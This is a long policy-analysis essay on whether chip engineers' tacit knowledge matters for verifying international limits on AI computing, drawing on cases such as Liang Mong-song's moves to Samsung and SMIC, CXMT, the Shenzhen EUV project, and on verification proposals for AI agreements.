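Yields were good soon after the machines started running. By October 2024 they were about 4 per cent higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Arizona fab delivers 4% more yield than comparable facilities in Taiwan*, which attributes the figure to Rick Cassidy, a TSMC executive. The company would not comment on it. TSMC had American subsidies at stake, so it had reason to welcome the news. These were also early results, from a small part of the fab's eventual output.

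If the figure is roughly right, TSMC can reproduce an advanced process on another continent with little or no loss of yield. It had the same recipes and equipment as in Taiwan, along with over a thousand people who had used them. Nobody knows how well it would have done without those people, though the company evidently thought they were worth the expense. Some of them were probably there to install machines or train Americans, so the total is a poor guide to how many yield experts a new fab needs.

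The early delay is weaker evidence of tacit knowledge than it looks, because it came from installing equipment and from labour disputes, before the fab had any yields to improve. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Arizona achieves production yields similar to those at its fabs* points out that Intel, which also has fabs in Arizona, never complained about a lack of skilled workers there. Perhaps Intel had trained its local staff over many years, or perhaps TSMC lacked people who knew how it did things.

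If yields stay high after most of the Taiwanese engineers have gone home, three years of working beside experienced colleagues will have been enough for local staff to take over. But TSMC does not publish its yields, so outsiders may never learn the result.

### A shortage of people, or of skill?

American chipmakers have said for decades that they cannot find enough skilled staff. *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (Karsten and Koslosky, 2026), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, draws on a review of the evidence, 3,441 job advertisements and a discussion with people from the industry in May 2025. It cites an estimate that American chip manufacturing was short of about 13,000 workers in 2022, including 7,000 engineers and 4,000 technicians and tradespeople. About 5 per cent of engineering posts were unfilled. Forecasts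 of the additional workers needed by the early 2030s range from 70,000 to 120,000.

A job may go unfilled because the employer pays too little or because there are too few graduates, so vacancies do not prove that the work depends on tacit knowledge. About a third of the jobs in American fabs require at most a high school diploma or a two-year degree. In Arizona, more than 900 people completed a ten-day technician course, but many of those who answered a survey were still looking for work because employers had slowed hiring.

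Training time is a better measure. In a 2023 government survey, firms said engineers new to the industry typically needed one to two years of extra training. The weapons laboratories thought a new designer needed about five years to become useful. The comparison is rough because only the chip figure includes people in routine jobs. Still, it suggests a government could train most of a fab's engineers faster than it could build and equip the fab.

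But that training takes place in a working fab, beside people who already know the job. A country without one would have nowhere to send its recruits unless another country took them. The industry's representatives at the 2025 discussion worried less about technicians, whom colleges can train fairly quickly, than about engineers and scientists with advanced degrees. They also wanted easier visas for such people, which gave them a reason to emphasise the shortage.

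### Know-how that sits in software and with suppliers

Fabs rely on manual work much less than they used to. A senior Intel engineer, writing in the company's journal, put factory automation at 5 per cent in 1975 and 60 per cent in 1997, and expected it to reach 80 per cent by 2003. Over the same period, by his figures, line yield rose from 40 to 90 per cent and die yield from 40 to 85 per cent. The figures are too round to be precise measurements. Better machines, cleaner rooms and better recipes also raised yields, but a robot that carries wafers the same way every time removes a source of variation that careful operators once had to control.

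The same engineer wrote that Intel's equipment suppliers "own the core competencies" in processing. ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, for example, knows more about its machines than any customer does, and its engineers help install and maintain them. This matters most for EUV lithography, which prints the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, because only ASML sells the machines. A chipmaker that buys one also gets a great deal of other people's skill, as does a biologist who buys a machine to copy DNA. A secret fab would lose the supplier's help as soon as the supplier stopped sending people.

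Fabs also record far more data than they used to. Staff once kept only samples or averages of the measurements from most steps, which made faults hard to trace later. According to *DML–LLM Hybrid Architecture*, the full record of a 25-wafer lot on an advanced node can reach 300 to 800 gigabytes, including images of defects and the logs of each machine. The paper proposes software that would combine these records to help engineers find the cause of a fault. If it works, somebody could copy the software and gain part of the engineers' skill in knowing where to look.

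Chipmakers are already using AI for this. Deloitte and the Global Semiconductor Alliance's *Semiconductor talent transformation study*, based on a survey in the summer of 2025, mentions an AI tool at Intel that helps engineers find the cause of problems, and work at ASML on machines that correct their own settings as parts age. These claims come from the companies and their suppliers. Only 56 people answered the survey, and fewer than half of them worked for firms that make chips. More than half named security as a main obstacle to using AI, and the study explains that process recipes are among a company's most valued assets. That firms guard recipes so closely suggests a competitor could make some use of them.

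Some of what engineers call tribal knowledge has simply never been written down. Vincent DeGiorgio, who has worked on risk in fabs for four decades, told TechSoda that he and more than 100 contributors had written theirs down in an 800-page handbook for newcomers. It covers hazards such as leaks, fires and power cuts, but not how to raise yields, knowledge that companies are less willing to share.

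Developing a new process still depends more on people. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (2023), Kanarik, Osowiecki and their colleagues at the American equipment maker Lam Research had engineers and computer algorithms compete at designing a simulated manufacturing step. The engineers did best early on, when there was little data and there were many options to try, and the algorithms had the advantage later. AI has improved a lot since the optimisation software used in the contest, so the engineers' early lead may have shrunk or disappeared. But the simulation left out problems that an engineer might notice in a real fab, such as a leaking valve or a badly fitted hose.

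Automation has probably reduced the skill needed to make chips more at older nodes than at the newest ones, because engineers have had years to find the older nodes' problems and write down the solutions. A government willing to use older chips would therefore depend less on experienced engineers, but it would need more chips and more electricity to get the same computing power.

### Individuals, teams and firms

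A technician may be able to hear that a pump is about to fail, and an engineer may have learned to recognise the causes of defects from their patterns on a wafer. Both can take these skills to another fab, where the skills will be most useful if the machines are the same.

Tuning a whole process is mostly teamwork. The person who runs the etching machines sees only part of a fault that began in lithography, so that person and the lithography specialist have to know each other's work well enough to find the fault together. Sims made this point about the many trades in a weapons laboratory, and it applies at least as well to a chipmaking process with a thousand steps.

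Other know-how belongs to the firm, including its records of earlier failures, sets of matched machines, rules for approving changes and relationships with suppliers. A thief could copy the records, but not the relationships or the habit of following the rules.

The best evidence on how much of an engineer's skill is specific to the firm comes from *Human capital and learning as a source of sustainable competitive advantage* (Hatch and Dyer, 2004), which compared how quickly chip manufacturers learned. Firms that selected their staff carefully and trained them well learned faster, and those with high staff turnover did markedly worse than their rivals. Firms that hired people with experience elsewhere in the industry learned more slowly, which suggests that an engineer's skill is not entirely portable.

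A fab's problems may be partly the cause of outside hiring rather than the result, since a fab in trouble loses staff and has to hire outsiders quickly. Hatch and Dyer also studied firms that already had working fabs and their own trained staff. An outsider who has to unlearn his old employer's methods may slow such a firm down, but in a new fab he may be the only person who has ever seen a process work.

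## What happened when chip engineers changed employers

If much of a chipmaker's know-how is in its engineers' heads, a rival that hires them should catch up faster. Engineers change employers often enough to provide something like a natural experiment. But the effect of hiring them is hard to isolate, because a company that hires a competitor's staff usually also buys machines, collects documents and spends heavily.

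### Liang Mong-song at Samsung

Liang Mong-song worked at TSMC for 17 years, and his name is on nearly 500 of the company's patents, according to Business Next. In 2006 TSMC passed him over for promotion to one of two top research posts, and in 2009 he left. That August he became a visiting professor at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, whose main backer is Samsung.

*The Liang Mong-song Story* (Chen 2015) draws on the confidential verdicts in the lawsuit that followed Liang's move from TSMC to Samsung. Before joining Samsung, he taught ten of its experienced employees at the company's training institute, inside its factory complex. The course took three hours a week, but he spent 340 of 630 days in South Korea. In July 2011, five months after his non-compete agreement expired, he became chief technology officer of the Samsung division that made processors. He took five former TSMC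 colleagues with him.

TSMC sued him late that year. It hired outside experts, who compared four generations of TSMC, Samsung and IBM chips under electron microscopes. Samsung had originally got its process from IBM, and its 65 nm chips looked like IBM's. Its 45, 32 and 28 nm chips looked more and more like TSMC's, and the experts listed seven parts of the process that were nearly identical. For example, one piece of silicon-germanium alloy was diamond-shaped in TSMC's and Samsung's chips and U-shaped in IBM's.

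Samsung could also have examined TSMC's chips under a microscope, so the shape alone does not prove that anyone passed it information. But an engineer can't learn how to etch a diamond-shaped part just from a picture of one, and someone who had already done it would save a lot of failed attempts. The comparison, which TSMC paid for, is fairly good evidence that Samsung changed direction around the time Liang arrived, but weaker evidence of what he contributed.

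Zafar's *SMIC & Chinese Pursuit of Latest 5nm Chip Process Will Be Gutted* reports that the judges acted to prevent a leak, though TSMC had not convinced them that Liang had actively leaked secrets. *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015), a summary by the Taiwanese law firm TIPLO, reports that the Supreme Court upheld a ban on his working for Samsung until the end of 2015. The court also forbade him to tell Samsung about TSMC's research staff, so that Samsung could not use the information to recruit them.

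An appeal court had first imposed the ban in May 2014. That December Samsung began mass production of 14 nm chips, at least six months before TSMC expected to start making its comparable product. Samsung had overtaken TSMC a little over five years after Liang began teaching, and about three and a half years after he formally joined Samsung. A professor close to TSMC's managers told Chen that the company would not have been in such bad shape if it had kept Liang. But Samsung already had a working process, its own fabs and engineers, and more money than almost any competitor, so it would surely have reached 14 nm without him, though nobody can say how much later.

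### The same engineer with and without new machines

Liang next worked for Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's biggest contract chipmaker. Verdict reports that Taiwanese executive Richard Chang founded it in 2000 with engineers he had hired from TSMC. In 2006 TSMC accused SMIC of copying its secrets word for word, "and even typographical error for typographical error", as quoted in LexisNexis' *TSMC v. SMIC*. The companies later settled. If the accusation was true, SMIC had taken documents as well as hiring people, because engineers working from memory would not reproduce typing errors.

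Liang became co-chief executive in October 2017, according to Yicai Global's *SMIC's Shares Dive After Co-CEO Is Said to Have Quit*. Zafar writes that 200 engineers came with him from Samsung. In December 2020 Liang threatened to resign because the board had appointed his former boss at TSMC, Chiang Shang-yi, above him. He wrote in his letter that in about three years, more than 2,000 engineers under him had developed five generations of technology, from 28 to 7 nm, which would take an average company more than ten years.

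Liang was angry and defending his record, and his count is generous, because it seems to include a 12 nm process that is usually considered a refinement of 14 nm. Still, SMIC did make 7 nm chips, and one appeared in a Huawei phone in August 2023, to general surprise. That was nearly six years after Liang arrived and about five years after TSMC started mass production at 7 nm.

Liang also wrote in the letter that SMIC had begun work on the hardest parts of 5 and 3 nm, but could start full development only when an EUV machine arrived. The machine never arrived. Liang withdrew his resignation and was still co-chief executive in 2021. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, July 2026) described SMIC's latest process as still in the 7 nm class, with denser circuits than before but much lower efficiency than its foreign competitors' processes.

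SMIC therefore went from 28 to 7 nm in about three years of development, and more than five years later it was still refining 7 nm. Presumably it still had most of its experienced engineers, and they had learned more in the meantime, but it lacked the next machine, an EUV scanner. Caixin's *Clash of Two Tech Whizzes Reflects Leading Chipmaker SMIC at Crossroads* (2020) had already pointed out that most of the 7 nm work needed imported equipment and materials. American sanctions also made spare parts, software and customers harder to get, so the missing scanner isn't the whole explanation. Still, of all these cases, this one comes closest to a comparison in which the people stayed the same, and it suggests that the machines mattered a great deal.

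SMIC does not publish its yields at 7 nm. Without EUV, it has to print the finest layers in several passes with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, and each extra pass is another chance to misalign the pattern. The state newspaper Global Times reported in *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* that Huawei has shipped more than 100 million devices with its Kirin processors since 2023. A fab with poor yields can still reach that volume by processing more wafers.

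It is also weak evidence about AI chips, which are several times larger than phone processors and so much more likely to contain a fatal defect. A fab could comfortably supply phone processors at a defect rate far too high for making large AI chips.

### Six hundred steps copied by hand

Samsung also makes DRAM memory chips. In February 2016 it became the first company to mass-produce "10-nanometre class" DRAM, whose features measure between 10 and 19 nm. Shaik (2025), in *Ten ex-Samsung employees arrested for leaking 10nm-class memory tech to China*, reports that this had taken five years and 1.6 trillion won, or more than a billion dollars. The company that became ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), now China's leading DRAM maker, was set up in China the same year.

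South Korean prosecutors say CXMT was built partly on Samsung's process. In January 2024 they indicted a former department head called Kim, who, according to DIGITIMES, had obtained data from people inside Samsung for CXMT's first development work. He was sentenced to seven years in prison. Prosecutors charged a researcher called Jeon in May 2025, and in December they announced charges against ten more former Samsung employees, including an executive. Reuters reports that five were in custody and five on bail.

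One researcher allegedly copied out the process before he left Samsung to join CXMT. Diep Anh (2025), in *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China*, reports that he wrote out all 600 steps by hand. He may have done this because handwriting leaves no trace in a company's computer logs.

An indictment gives only the prosecution's side, but the alleged copying of 600 steps suggests that the engineers' memories were not enough. CXMT also hired the engineers instead of just paying for the notes, which suggests that the notes were not enough either. It apparently wanted both, much as Iraq got both design data and the German engineers who could explain it. TechSpot reports that prosecutors described five of the ten as key development staff.

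According to OODA Loop's *Prosecutors Indict Former Samsung Executive and Others for Leaking 'K-Semiconductor' Technology*, prosecutors concluded that CXMT had used the technology and succeeded in mass production. Korean press reports date this to 2023, seven years after Samsung. CXMT had announced a first, less ambitious DRAM chip in 2019, so the length of the delay depends on which product counts. If the 2023 date is used, CXMT took longer to reproduce the process than Samsung had taken to develop it, just as the Soviet Union took longer to copy the American bomb than the Americans had taken to invent it. Both copiers were building an industry at the same time, whereas Samsung had been making DRAM for decades.

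CXMT had other help. It bought most of its machines abroad, had generous state backing, and says that it started from the patents and documents of Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), another article in Chinese state media, reports that CXMT announced mass production of its fifth-generation DRAM in September 2026. Notes taken from Samsung around 2016 would be of limited use for that, so CXMT's staff have either learned to develop processes themselves or found newer sources. The prosecutors still think that the stolen process at least prepared the way for the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

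### The machine in Shenzhen

An EUV machine fires a laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second, turning them into a plasma that gives off extreme ultraviolet light. Mirrors guide the light onto the wafer. ASML built its first working prototype in 2001 and needed nearly two more decades before its customers sold chips made with the technology. The company says it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China.

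Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype chipmaking machine. The prototype, finished in early 2025, produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not made a working chip. The report relies mainly on two anonymous people who knew the project, and the Chinese authorities did not comment.

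The team included former ASML engineers, many of them born in China and recently retired. One received an identity card in a false name when he arrived, and then recognised old colleagues who were also using false names. Since 2019 China had offered chip specialists abroad signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. The sources told Reuters that copying the machines would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans.

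The project also salvaged components from older ASML machines, bought others second-hand through intermediaries, and used restricted parts from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble parts from lithography machines while a camera at each desk films the work. They earn a bonus for every component they reassemble. The laboratory is in effect recording the skill as its staff acquire it. If that works, the laboratory will need the retired engineers less each year.

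The prototype's weakest part is its optics. ASML buys its mirrors from the German company Zeiss, which takes months to make them, and the Chinese researchers have struggled to get anything comparable. ASML's former employees could explain what the mirrors had to do, but making them was never their job. British veterans of Los Alamos had a similar problem with plutonium.

The first light came about six years after the recruitment drive began in 2019. The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Either would be far quicker than ASML's two decades. Some of that speed would come from the veterans, some from the parts, and some from knowing that EUV lithography works. Jeff Koch, an analyst who used to work at ASML, made this last point when he said that China was not "starting from zero".

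### Where Chinese lithography stood in late 2026

No one had reported a working chip from the Shenzhen machine by August 2026, when *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) still described an EUV prototype that had produced no chips. In October, the head of Huawei's consumer business confirmed that China was developing EUV equipment but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026).

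Chinese start-ups have meanwhile begun to show light sources, one component of EUV lithography machines. Langdao Silex, founded in 2024 and based on plasma research at Tsinghua University, exhibited one in Shanghai. *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026) gives its power as a little over 15 watts, while commercial machines need hundreds. The company's staff expected to need three to five years to reach production. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in November that another start-up, EUVIC Optics, had raised about $7 million to develop a source that can already be used to inspect chips for defects.

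Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a commercially viable machine within ten years. They suspect that companies announce prototypes partly to attract funding and persuade Washington that its export controls are pointless. People inside the Shenzhen project know more, but may be too hopeful about their own work. A test chip in 2030 would be compatible with both views, because a machine that prints one chip can be years away from printing thousands a day.

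China has made more progress with DUV machines. Li (2026) reports in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that a Chinese model has gone into production. According to bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML*, a Ukrainian summary of reporting by The Information, the maker planned five machines in 2026 and about 20 in 2027, with some critical parts still coming from Japan. ASML expected to deliver about 130 machines of this type in 2026.

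### How governments restrict chip engineers

Several governments already restrict chip engineers' work much as they restrict exports of chipmaking machines. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department issued export controls that covered people as well as goods. American citizens, permanent residents and companies needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips at fabs in China, including by servicing machines, even if they used no American equipment. The rule applied to fabs making processors at 16 or 14 nm and below, DRAM at 18 nm and below, or flash memory with 128 or more layers.

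The Department did this by extending an American export regulation on Americans who help foreign nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons programmes. The same regulation now also covers Americans who help advanced Chinese fabs.

The restriction on people took effect five days later. ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China, and American equipment makers pulled their staff out of YMTC, a Chinese maker of flash memory. Americans in senior jobs at Chinese chip companies had to choose between keeping their jobs and keeping their American citizenship. The Department spent the following weeks explaining whom it had meant the rule to cover, and a year later it exempted most Americans who worked for companies based in the United States or in certain allied countries.

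Those weeks showed how much Chinese fabs relied on their suppliers' visiting engineers, but not that a fab would fail without them. SMIC's 7 nm chip appeared in Huawei's phone ten months later. The same package of controls also restricted equipment, so nobody can separate the effect of losing the engineers from that of losing the machines. American legislators evidently still think service matters. The MATCH Act, which a House committee approved in April 2026, would stop ASML from maintaining machines that SMIC, CXMT and three other Chinese firms already own. It was still before Congress that summer.

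Taiwan has gone further with its own citizens. In 2021 it told recruitment firms to stop advertising chip jobs in mainland China. A 2022 law made it a crime, punishable by up to 12 years in prison, to pass the country's most important technologies to a foreign power. The official list of these technologies includes chipmaking at 14 nm and below. People who work on listed technologies with substantial government funding need permission to visit the mainland, and the requirement can last up to three years after they leave the job.

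South Korea charged the former Samsung employees under its laws on trade secrets and industrial technology. A separate 2022 law lets a company that holds designated technology name key specialists, agree with them on limits to working for foreign competitors, and ask the government for records of their travel abroad. An inspector would want something very similar, but this law gives the information to the employer.

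The Netherlands was further behind. In December 2025 its defence ministry told Reuters it was still developing rules requiring universities and research institutes to screen people before giving them access to sensitive technology. European privacy law also limits how much ASML can track its former employees. The company can sue, but that may not help much. In 2019 it won $845 million from a former engineer accused of stealing secrets, who declared bankruptcy and carried on in Beijing with government support.

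China restricts its engineers less formally. Huawei's chip staff often sleep at work and may not go home during the week, and those on sensitive tasks have limited use of their phones. Reuters' sources also said that some recruits with foreign citizenship had received Chinese passports and kept their old ones, although China prohibits dual citizenship. An engineer who already has another citizenship can easily escape an American rule that depends on citizenship.

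### Keeping know-how in, and showing how it is used

All these measures are meant to stop knowledge from leaving a country or reaching a rival. Personnel verification would instead let other states check where a government's specialists work, so that they could see it was keeping an agreement. Those states would need to be able to read the government's declarations, whereas a travel ban can work even if its list of names is secret.

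Keeping expertise from a rival and verifying specialists can also interfere with each other. TSMC asked the court to stop Liang from identifying its research staff because a rival could use the names to recruit its best engineers. A government that has spent years hiding such names will not readily give them to inspectors from the country that is trying to hire those people. When suppliers withdrew their staff from Chinese fabs in 2022, foreigners lost some of the people who regularly saw what was inside.

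Still, the national controls show that some of the record-keeping is practical. South Korean companies can already identify key staff and ask about their travel, and Taiwan has had to decide which technologies count. The Shenzhen project shows how a government could get round such records. An engineer living on site under a false name would not appear on any employer's list, although his former colleagues might notice that he had vanished. But some clues were public. Lin Nan, who once led ASML's work on light sources, had moved to a Shanghai institute where his team filed eight EUV patents in 18 months. Anyone following him could have learned that China was working hard on light sources, though not that it had a prototype in Shenzhen.

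### What the engineers' new employers already had

Each of these employers appears to have caught up faster because of the people it hired. Samsung overtook TSMC, SMIC reached 7 nm, CXMT learned to make modern DRAM, and the Shenzhen laboratory produced light from a type of machine China had never been able to buy. The evidence is strongest for Shenzhen, where insiders said the work depended on the veterans, and weakest for Samsung, which had the most to build on. There is no reliable figure for the time saved in any of these cases.

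Cases like these attract attention because the new employer did well. Chiang Shang-yi's move was less successful. He had run research at TSMC, where he was Liang's superior, and by 2020 had 45 years in the industry. In 2019 he left SMIC's board to lead Hongxin, a new company in Wuhan that planned to build an advanced fab. It ran out of money before it produced anything, and he resigned within a year. He was as likely as anybody to succeed through expertise alone, so Hongxin's failure suggests that expertise is not enough to start a chip industry.

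The employers that succeeded all had equipment or an existing industry for their recruits to work with. Samsung had its fabs and a process from IBM. When Liang joined SMIC, it was 17 years old, had working fabs and could still import most of what he needed. CXMT was new, but it could buy machines on the open market. Even the Shenzhen team, the most secretive of them, had old ASML parts to take apart and thousands of engineers in companies and institutes across China.

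## Whether chip engineers make a stronger case than weapons scientists

Chip engineers, like weapons specialists, can do little without machines and materials. But a disarmament agreement closes the weapons plants, so an inspector would be dealing with specialists who have had to find other work. A limit on AI computing power would probably leave the chip industry running, and its engineers would openly do the same work a secret fab would need from them.

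| | Weapons specialists | Chip engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit skill | Judging designs and working unusual metals; a crude bomb needs less of both | Finding faults in a process with up to 2,000 steps; older chips need less of this |
| People needed | About 400 over the life of South Africa's programme, apart from those who enriched the uranium | Probably more than 1,000 for one advanced fab |
| How skill ages | People forget without practice, but an old design still works | Quickly, as long as the industry keeps moving to new nodes |
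| Lawful practice | Related work, but almost none on the weapon itself | The same work every day in commercial fabs |
| Scarce inputs | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Lithography machines, above all EUV |
| Telling innocent work from guilty | Hard for machinists and engineers, easier for bomb designers | Very hard, because lawful and secret fabs need the same work |

### Why chip engineers' skill may matter more

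South Africa made six bombs in about ten years, so its staff could work on each one until it was right. A secret fab has to make thousands of chips, and its usable output depends on how many of them work.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips as an example of what a large training run might need. In a small secret fab that processes 1,000 wafers a month, engineers who held defects to 0.1 per square centimetre would get about 27 large AI chips from each wafer and have 100,000 in under four months. Novices who could only get defects down to 0.5 per square centimetre would get about one chip per wafer and need roughly eight years. They would improve over that time, so the real gap would be smaller, but no weapons case suggests that veterans make a bomb programme even close to twenty times faster.

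A government might settle for older chips, as it might settle for a crude bomb, but they would need more electricity to do the same work. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and think this is too little to reveal a secret data centre. They also cite an estimate that the work chips can do per watt increases by a factor of about 1.6 each year. Chips five years behind would therefore need about ten times as much power, or more than 60 megawatts, which is harder to hide. The true multiple is probably lower, because part of the gain comes from better chip designs, which a secret fab could copy.

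A secret fab also needs people with recent experience. An engineer who left a leading fab ten years ago knows a process that the industry has since replaced. By contrast, nine of the 11 weapons specialists on Israel's list had worked in a programme that Iran wound down more than twenty years earlier, and Israel still thought them worth killing. A government could staff a secret fab partly with recent retirees, as the Shenzhen laboratory did, but it would have to take most of the staff from working fabs, where colleagues might notice their absence. Verifiers could also watch engineers for only a short time after they leave the industry.

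An agreement might slow this ageing, however. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. The treaty would also restrict research into better ways of making AI chips. If this restriction froze the technology, engineers who knew the best process in the first year would still know it ten years later, and inspectors would have to keep them on the list.

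### Why watching them would reveal less

Even if chip engineers' skill matters more, an inspector may not learn much from watching them. Iraq's weapons specialists lost much of their ability once they stopped doing the work. Chip engineers would practise every day and train recruits, so the number of skilled people would not shrink and inspectors could never stop checking.

The chip workforce is also very large. Baker and colleagues put TSMC's staff alone at around 100,000. If a country had 100,000 people with suitable experience and a tenth left their employers each year, inspectors would see 10,000 departures. A secret fab that recruited 1,000 people over two years would raise the annual figure to 10,500, but so could a good year for hiring. South Africa's weapons programme had a staff of 230, so fifty people leaving for the same new employer would have been conspicuous.

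Chip engineers' work would rarely look suspicious either. Few civilian jobs involve casting uranium for a bomb core, but an engineer who tunes a process for phone processors is already doing work that would be needed at a secret AI chip fab. The chips themselves are much easier to tell apart. According to Scher and colleagues, inspectors could recognise today's AI chips by their large, fast memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, the main calculation in AI. Inspectors could therefore learn more from a factory's chips than from its engineers' careers.

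Machines are even easier to check, because inspectors can count and seal them, and machines cannot train replacements. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 facilities that make cutting-edge AI chips. Scher and colleagues report that TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and that probably only two or three plants support the 5-nanometre process behind most AI chips. Two or three companies dominate production of the memory used with these chips. Scher and Thiergart think tracking critical equipment such as EUV machines could probably prevent secret chip production for years.

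Counting EUV machines would not be enough, because SMIC made 7 nm chips without them. It used older DUV machines, which are much more common, so counting those would be less reassuring. Even SMIC took years to get good yields from DUV machines at 7 nm. Engineers who can do this are scarcer than the machines, so if inspectors follow any chip engineers, they should start with these.

Such skill also matters less when the limit is stricter. Scher and colleagues' treaty would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or chips of equal power, outside monitored facilities. Even the incompetent fab in the example above, with one working chip per wafer, could make more than sixty times that number in a month. That is still far fewer than 100,000 chips, but it means a government with poor engineers could seriously violate a very strict limit. Inspectors would then have to rely even more on finding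 the machines.

These points count against registering a whole industry, but there is a better case for listing a small number of senior engineers who have already brought an advanced process to good yields. South Korean law already lets companies name such specialists. Inspectors would learn more from the disappearance of ten of them than from a thousand ordinary job changes.

### How large a project can stay secret

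A secret fab can also give itself away through its staff, whatever their skills. If each worker has a chance *p* of exposing the project in a year, and workers act independently, the chance that a project with *n* workers comes to light within *t* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nt*). Over three years this gives:

| Yearly chance per worker | 50 workers | 230 workers | 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14% | 50% | 95% |
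| 0.01% | 1.5% | 7% | 26% |

At the higher rate, a fab with 1,000 workers would very probably be discovered, while a team of fifty would probably stay hidden. A government can put fifty bomb designers in one building and watch them closely, but it can't run an advanced fab with so few people. This gives personnel checks an advantage in chipmaking, although a bomb programme that has to enrich its own uranium also needs a large staff.

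The answer depends heavily on the chance of exposure per worker, which nobody has measured. At the lower rate, the same fab has about a 74 per cent chance of staying secret for three years. Iraq's nuclear weapons programme employed several thousand people by early 1991, yet much of it stayed hidden until inspectors arrived after the war. For 3,000 workers over three years, the formula gives near certainty of exposure at the higher rate and a 59 per cent chance at the lower one, so Iraq fits the lower rate much better. The press first reported China's secret lithography project about six years after its recruitment drive began, though foreign intelligence agencies may have known about it sooner.

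Workers don't act independently, either. A government that frightens one of them into silence probably frightens the others, and one that mistreats its staff gives all of them a reason to talk. If inspectors think the two rates in the table are equally likely, and that the correct one applies to every worker, they have about a 60 per cent chance of learning about the 1,000-person fab. If they used the average of the two rates instead, they would overestimate that chance at 81 per cent.

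A government can make its staff less likely to report a violation by vetting and watching them. Baker and colleagues warn that a violator might involve only a small group of such people. An agreement could make reporting more likely again by making it safer. Baker and colleagues suggest that employers regularly send staff to an office that the inspectors control, for visits of equal length, so that a whistleblower would not stand out. Raising each employee's yearly chance of reporting from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent would do more to expose a fab of 1,000 people than any list of experts.

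### People as witnesses and people as carriers of skill

An electrician who wires a secret clean room can be as good a witness as the engineer who tunes the process, but would hardly belong on a list of people who could rebuild a fab. Proposals for AI agreements mostly focus on witnesses. Three of the four main proposals discussed here share an author, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so their consensus is weaker evidence than it looks.

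Baker and colleagues give the clearest reasons for their approach. They want whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work because large groups struggle to collude without leaks. Their list of people who might know about a hidden data centre includes builders, security guards, suppliers, and finance and legal staff. Few of these people have rare skills, and they don't need any to reveal the data centre. A source with hardware manufacturing experience also told them that many people at a chipmaker would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, because software enforces the approvals and staff test for anomalies.

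Rare skill can help inspectors work out who might know about a violation. A government that wanted to defeat the security features in AI chips would probably need specialists in hardware security, and Baker and colleagues think inspectors might be able to identify most of the leading ones and give them a chance to report a violation. One academic they interviewed put the number of such researchers in the United States at 100 to 200, and another counted at least 200 in Europe. Inspectors would be asking these specialists what they had seen, not trying to stop them from using their skill elsewhere.

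Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, uses rarity in much the same way. He lists 28 possible measures for checking that nobody is doing banned research and expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be best at finding secret projects. He estimates that tens of thousands of people at most could plausibly advance the most capable AI, which limits how many people inspectors need to watch. For chip factories, he proposes instead that manufacturers, who see their customers' designs, could help inspectors check whether new chips were the product of banned research.

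Scher and Thiergart state most clearly that chip engineers matter for their skill. In a three-sentence entry on tracking personnel, they estimate that hundreds to thousands of experts could contribute to advanced AI, chip design or chip manufacturing, and write that building a state-of-the-art domestic chip industry would be very difficult without them. They suggest confirming that these people are not working on secret national projects, and think such checks could start within a year. Elsewhere they call tracking promising but warn that it raises privacy and national sovereignty concerns.

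This comes close to the argument about weapons scientists but leaves out the step about tacit knowledge. The entry does not address whether the experts could write down their skill, or how much longer a government would need without them. An engineer may be indispensable only because too few people are trained, in which case a government could train more. Scher and Thiergart list interviews and whistleblowers separately from tracking, so they evidently think tracking serves a different purpose. None of these proposals develops the argument that chip engineers should be watched because of their tacit knowledge.

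One provision of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bears on how skill spreads. It would forbid governments to teach or supervise prohibited research, as well as to fund or publish it. The ban on teaching and supervision would matter most for knowledge that people can pass on only by working together. A ban on publishing alone would not stop an experienced researcher from training a student, but this provision would, if governments obeyed it.

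They rely on factories and machines to prevent secret chipmaking, and suggest monitoring processor and memory production, the later assembly steps and the supply of EUV machines. They would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment more tightly than sales of chips, because a country could join the treaty, build up an industry and then withdraw. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) argue that neutral third parties could help with the related problem of checking whether chips were tampered with during manufacturing.

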